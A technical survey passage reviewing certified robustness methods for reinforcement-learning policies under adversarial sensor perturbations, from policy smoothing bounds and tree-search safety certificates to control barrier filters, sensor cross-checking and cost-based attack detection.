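*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) obtained certificates by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the policy's observation at each step. If the noise typically moves a reading by about 0.3, an attacker's shift of 0.05 looks much like ordinary noise, so it can't change the policy's behavior much on average, however sharply the network reacts to its input.

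The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\tilde s_t-s_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B.$$

It can spread the budget evenly or save it for a few critical steps, and it can adapt to everything that has happened so far. Suppose that with the noise but no attacker, an episode has some outcome with probability $p$. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of that outcome is at least

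$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues used the theorem to certify reward, but it holds for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an episode's cost stayed within its limit.

Suppose a policy completes 99% of its episodes safely and the attacker changes each observation by a vector of length 0.05. Over $T$ steps, $B=0.05\sqrt T$. The table gives the guaranteed chance of a safe episode at two noise levels.

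| Steps | Total budget $B$ | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.002 | 0.38 |

More noise gives a better guarantee, but only if the policy can still complete 99% of its episodes safely with that noise. This would be hard in the Run task, where noise of 0.6 on the car's speed reading would make speeds of 1.5 and 2 barely distinguishable. Even uniform noise of at most 0.05 pushed some of Liu and colleagues' undefended policies over their limit.

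A limit of 0.05 on the Euclidean length of the whole change is also much stricter than the limit of 0.05 per coordinate used in most attack experiments. If an attacker changes each of an observation's 16 coordinates by 0.05, the change has a length of 0.2, and the guarantee over 30 steps with a noise of 0.3 falls from 0.92 to 0.09.

The same theorem can bound the average cost. Suppose 1% of unattacked episodes have a cost of 20 and the rest have none. With noise of 0.3 and the original budget, the average cost under attack is at most 1.6 over 30 steps, which is within a limit of 5. Over 300 steps the bound is 14, so the policy might exceed the limit.

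### When the worst case is unrealistic

Kumar and colleagues prove that nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the environment. In their worst case, the episode's outcome depends on one coordinate of the first observation. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the episode might be safe only when the noise in that coordinate is below 0.70, which happens 99% of the time. The attacker uses its entire budget to raise that coordinate.

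The certificate's formula allows for a single perturbation that affects the whole episode. Few real tasks are so fragile, and the certificate is weakest where an early mistake matters little later. In a version of the video game Pong that ended after one point, typically about 100 steps, the certified performance was better than what an undefended policy achieved under an actual attack. The same was true of Cart-Pole. In a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points, the certificate was practically useless because each point starts almost afresh, so a single perturbation can't affect the whole game.

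The certificates are also statistical. Kumar and colleagues estimated each policy's unattacked performance from 10,000 episodes, and the resulting bounds hold with 95% confidence. The noisy policies did considerably better under the researchers' attack than the certificates guaranteed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak.

### Certifying that a car reaches no unsafe state

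*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presents a method that computes a certified perturbation size for a given policy and starting state. An attacker who alters every observation by that much can't cause a single safety violation within a fixed number of steps.

The method, called TASC, builds a tree of possible futures:

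1. It simulates the drive without an attack and checks that it is safe.
2. At each step, verification software bounds the networks' outputs over all images within the perturbation size. This gives a list of every action the attacker might be able to cause.
3. If the list contains more than one action, TASC simulates what would happen after each of them.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, TASC tries a larger perturbation size. Otherwise, it returns the last size that passed.

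The list in the second step may include actions that no permitted image would cause, so the certified size is safe but may be lower than the true limit.

A car with five possible actions at each step has about 30 billion action sequences over 15 steps. But small perturbations usually can't change the action, so most of these sequences never occur. Wu and colleagues report that TASC explored fewer than one in 100,000 of the nodes in the full tree of sequences at this horizon.

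The experiments used three Highway-env scenarios: a three-lane highway, a two-way road and a highway exit. A state counted as unsafe if the car had collided or was within one unit of distance of another vehicle. Neither ordinary policies nor those with standard adversarial training received meaningful certificates. A policy with a separate network for estimating other cars' positions achieved the best balance of reward and certified safety. Its training penalized both bad decisions and wrong position estimates under perturbations of one to three brightness levels out of 255.

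This kind of certificate is stricter than a limit on average cost because it rules out even one violation. But it covers at most 15 steps from one starting state, and it requires a simulator that correctly predicts the result of every action. On the three-lane highway, the other cars kept a constant speed, so a driver who reacted to the certified car, or tried to hit it, could produce a future that isn't in the tree.

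### A certificate for cautious objectives

An average can hide rare disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certified a measure that penalizes variation. If $R$ is an episode's total reward, the measure is

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb E[R]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}[R],\qquad \beta<0.$$

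With $\beta=-0.4$, a policy with an average reward of 10 and a variance of 4 scores about 9.2. The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on a noisy policy's average reward by solving an optimization problem. It searches over every distribution of episodes that is close enough to the unattacked one, rather than over individual attacks, because this larger set is easier to search.

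Li, Panda and Xiang tested policies for landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than those trained on average reward, especially at larger attack budgets, but too much caution lowered the scores. The repair task suggests that moderate caution helps because a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, which makes it more likely to make the same decision when a reading is slightly wrong. However, the certificate covers only reward, so a policy could have a high certified score and still break a separate cost limit.

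The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, but the stated problem allows attacks at every step. Kumar and colleagues' theorem appears to fill this gap for the two kinds of budget in the experiments, because it shows that spreading the budget over more steps gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. The published pseudocode also applies the exponential at every step instead of once to the total reward, presumably a misprint.

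The bounds can't be informative at the largest budgets tested. In the spacecraft task, the noise was 0.05 and the total budget went up to 1. Under the smoothing formula, an outcome with a 99% chance without an attack is guaranteed only a 5% chance at a budget of 0.2, and practically none at 1. Li, Panda and Xiang don't report testing their certified policies against attacks, so it is unknown how far the bounds are from the real worst case.

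### Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out. It lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one, usually with the closest safe alternative. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the state $x$ is safely inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if

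$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The nearer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall, $h$ is its distance from the wall in meters, and $\alpha(h)=h$. The filter lets it drive at up to 1 meter per second when it is 1 meter away and up to 10 centimeters per second when it is 10 centimeters away, so it never reaches the wall. But if an attacker makes the distance reading 20 centimeters too long, the filter still permits 20 centimeters per second when the robot is touching the wall. The filter and the policy both fail because they use the same false reading.

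Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this error:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-e\,\big(c_1+c_2\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state, $u$ is the action and $e$ is the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ reflect how quickly the terms of the original condition change with the state. For the robot, $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0$, so its speed may not exceed the distance reading minus $e$. With $e=0.2$, the robot can't hit the wall even under the attack. When the reading is accurate, the robot stops 20 centimeters short of the wall.

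Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. When the tilt reading was off by a constant 0.2, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe region, while the robust filter kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt, with errors of up to about 0.2.

The guarantee depends on knowing the error bound $e$ in advance. Engineers might get this bound for a simple sensor from its specifications, but an attacked camera network can make much larger errors than it does in ordinary tests. The safe region may also contain states where no action satisfies the stricter condition. Designers often let the filter relax the condition in such states, which weakens the guarantee.

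### Computing the error bound during an attack

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates, while the machine is running, how much error an attack of an assumed size could cause. At each step, verification software finds the range of states that the perception network could report for any image within $\epsilon$ of the received one, and the filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error. The filter blocks an action if it could take the machine from any state in the range out of the robust invariant set, which is the set of states from which the machine can stay safe despite disturbances.

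In a simulated test of the filter, an aircraft taxied along a runway using small camera images to estimate its position and heading. An attack with perturbations of up to 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the filtered aircraft stayed on it from the same starting position. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, fast enough for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds.

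The proof requires one direction of control to be safe for every state in the uncertain range. This is plausible near the left edge of a runway, where steering right helps whatever the aircraft's exact position. The requirement could fail with an obstacle straight ahead, if the aircraft needs to turn left from some of the possible positions and right from others. The proof also covers only systems with a single control, such as the rudder angle, and the offline calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which the aircraft had only three.

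Rober and colleagues argue that some earlier robust barrier functions guarantee only that the system stays in an enlarged version of the safe region. A strong attack could therefore push the system out of the actual safe region even though the proof is correct.

### Cross-checking sensors

Neither of these methods works if the attacker can report any value. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, allow changes of any size but assume that the attacker controls at most a fixed number of sensors. For every group of sensors that could be free of tampering, their filter searches for a state that fits the group's recent readings, the past commands and a known limit on ordinary noise. It discards groups whose readings contradict each other. The chosen action must then be safe for every state that remains plausible.

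For example, if one sensor measures a drone as 3 meters from a fence and another measures 8 meters, the filter treats both distances as possible until the drone's movements rule one out. Tan and colleagues tested the filter on a real drone with two sources for each position and velocity reading. During a sensor attack, the drone behaved safely only with the filter.

The proof assumes that there is always an action that is safe for every plausible state, which is hard to verify. When the filter found no such action in the experiments, it commanded the drone to stop moving. The number of groups also grows quickly. With eight sensors, it rises from 8 when the attacker controls one sensor to 28 when the attacker controls two. The method would offer little protection against most of the observation attacks in simulation, because those alter every coordinate and leave no uncompromised sensors to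 compare.

### Filters with inaccurate models

A filter can fail even without an attacker if its model of the machine is wrong. Kushwaha (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a filter makes a learned policy safe only if the filter's model is accurate in the states the policy visits. On six control tasks, no episode violated a constraint that the filter protected. However, simulated walking and running robots exceeded a speed limit in up to 2.4% of steps despite the filter. A safety margin large enough to certify the limit eliminated most of the reward.

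The filter can also stall training, because it can turn several different actions into the same safe one, so the policy gets no information about which was better. This happened in 4 of 10 runs until Kushwaha penalized the policy for actions the filter had to correct.

A filter can also help against an adversary that acts in the environment, if the filter's model includes the strongest push or obstruction the adversary can cause. For example, a filter that assumes other cars keep a constant speed gives no guarantee against a driver who brakes on purpose.

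### Detecting an attack from its cost

An operator who watches only the reward will miss a reward-stealthy attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the cost that a critic predicts with the cost that actually occurs. They cite 2018 work by Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, who detected attacks through inconsistencies in a policy's value estimates. A simple version would track

$$c_t+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q_c(s_t,a_t),$$

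the cost of one step plus the predicted future cost afterwards, minus the cost predicted beforehand. With an accurate critic and no attack, this averages about zero. If a car expected to have no violations suddenly has one at every step, the total rises quickly.

The monitor needs a reliable measurement of cost. If an attacker lowers a car's speed reading, the car can break the speed limit while its sensor shows a permitted speed. A monitor using that sensor would record no violations, and its record would match the critic's predictions. The monitor would need an independent speedometer, but the designer might do better to give that reading to the policy or the filter. An inaccurate cost critic would also cause false alarms.

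Zhu and colleagues did not test their proposal. No one appears to have published a test of such a detector on a constrained policy, against either existing attacks or an attacker who knows how the detector works.

Such an attacker could keep costs just below the alarm level. If the cost limit is 5 and the alarm sounds at an episode cost of 15, the attacker can aim for 14 in every episode, almost three times the limit. Lowering the alarm level reduces the possible damage but causes more false alarms, because costs also vary between ordinary episodes.

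Tan and colleagues note that checking each sensor separately for unusual statistics fails against a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back earlier, genuine readings. Cross-checking sensors can expose the replayed readings if some sensors are uncompromised, but it can't detect an adversary that acts in the environment, because all the readings are then accurate.
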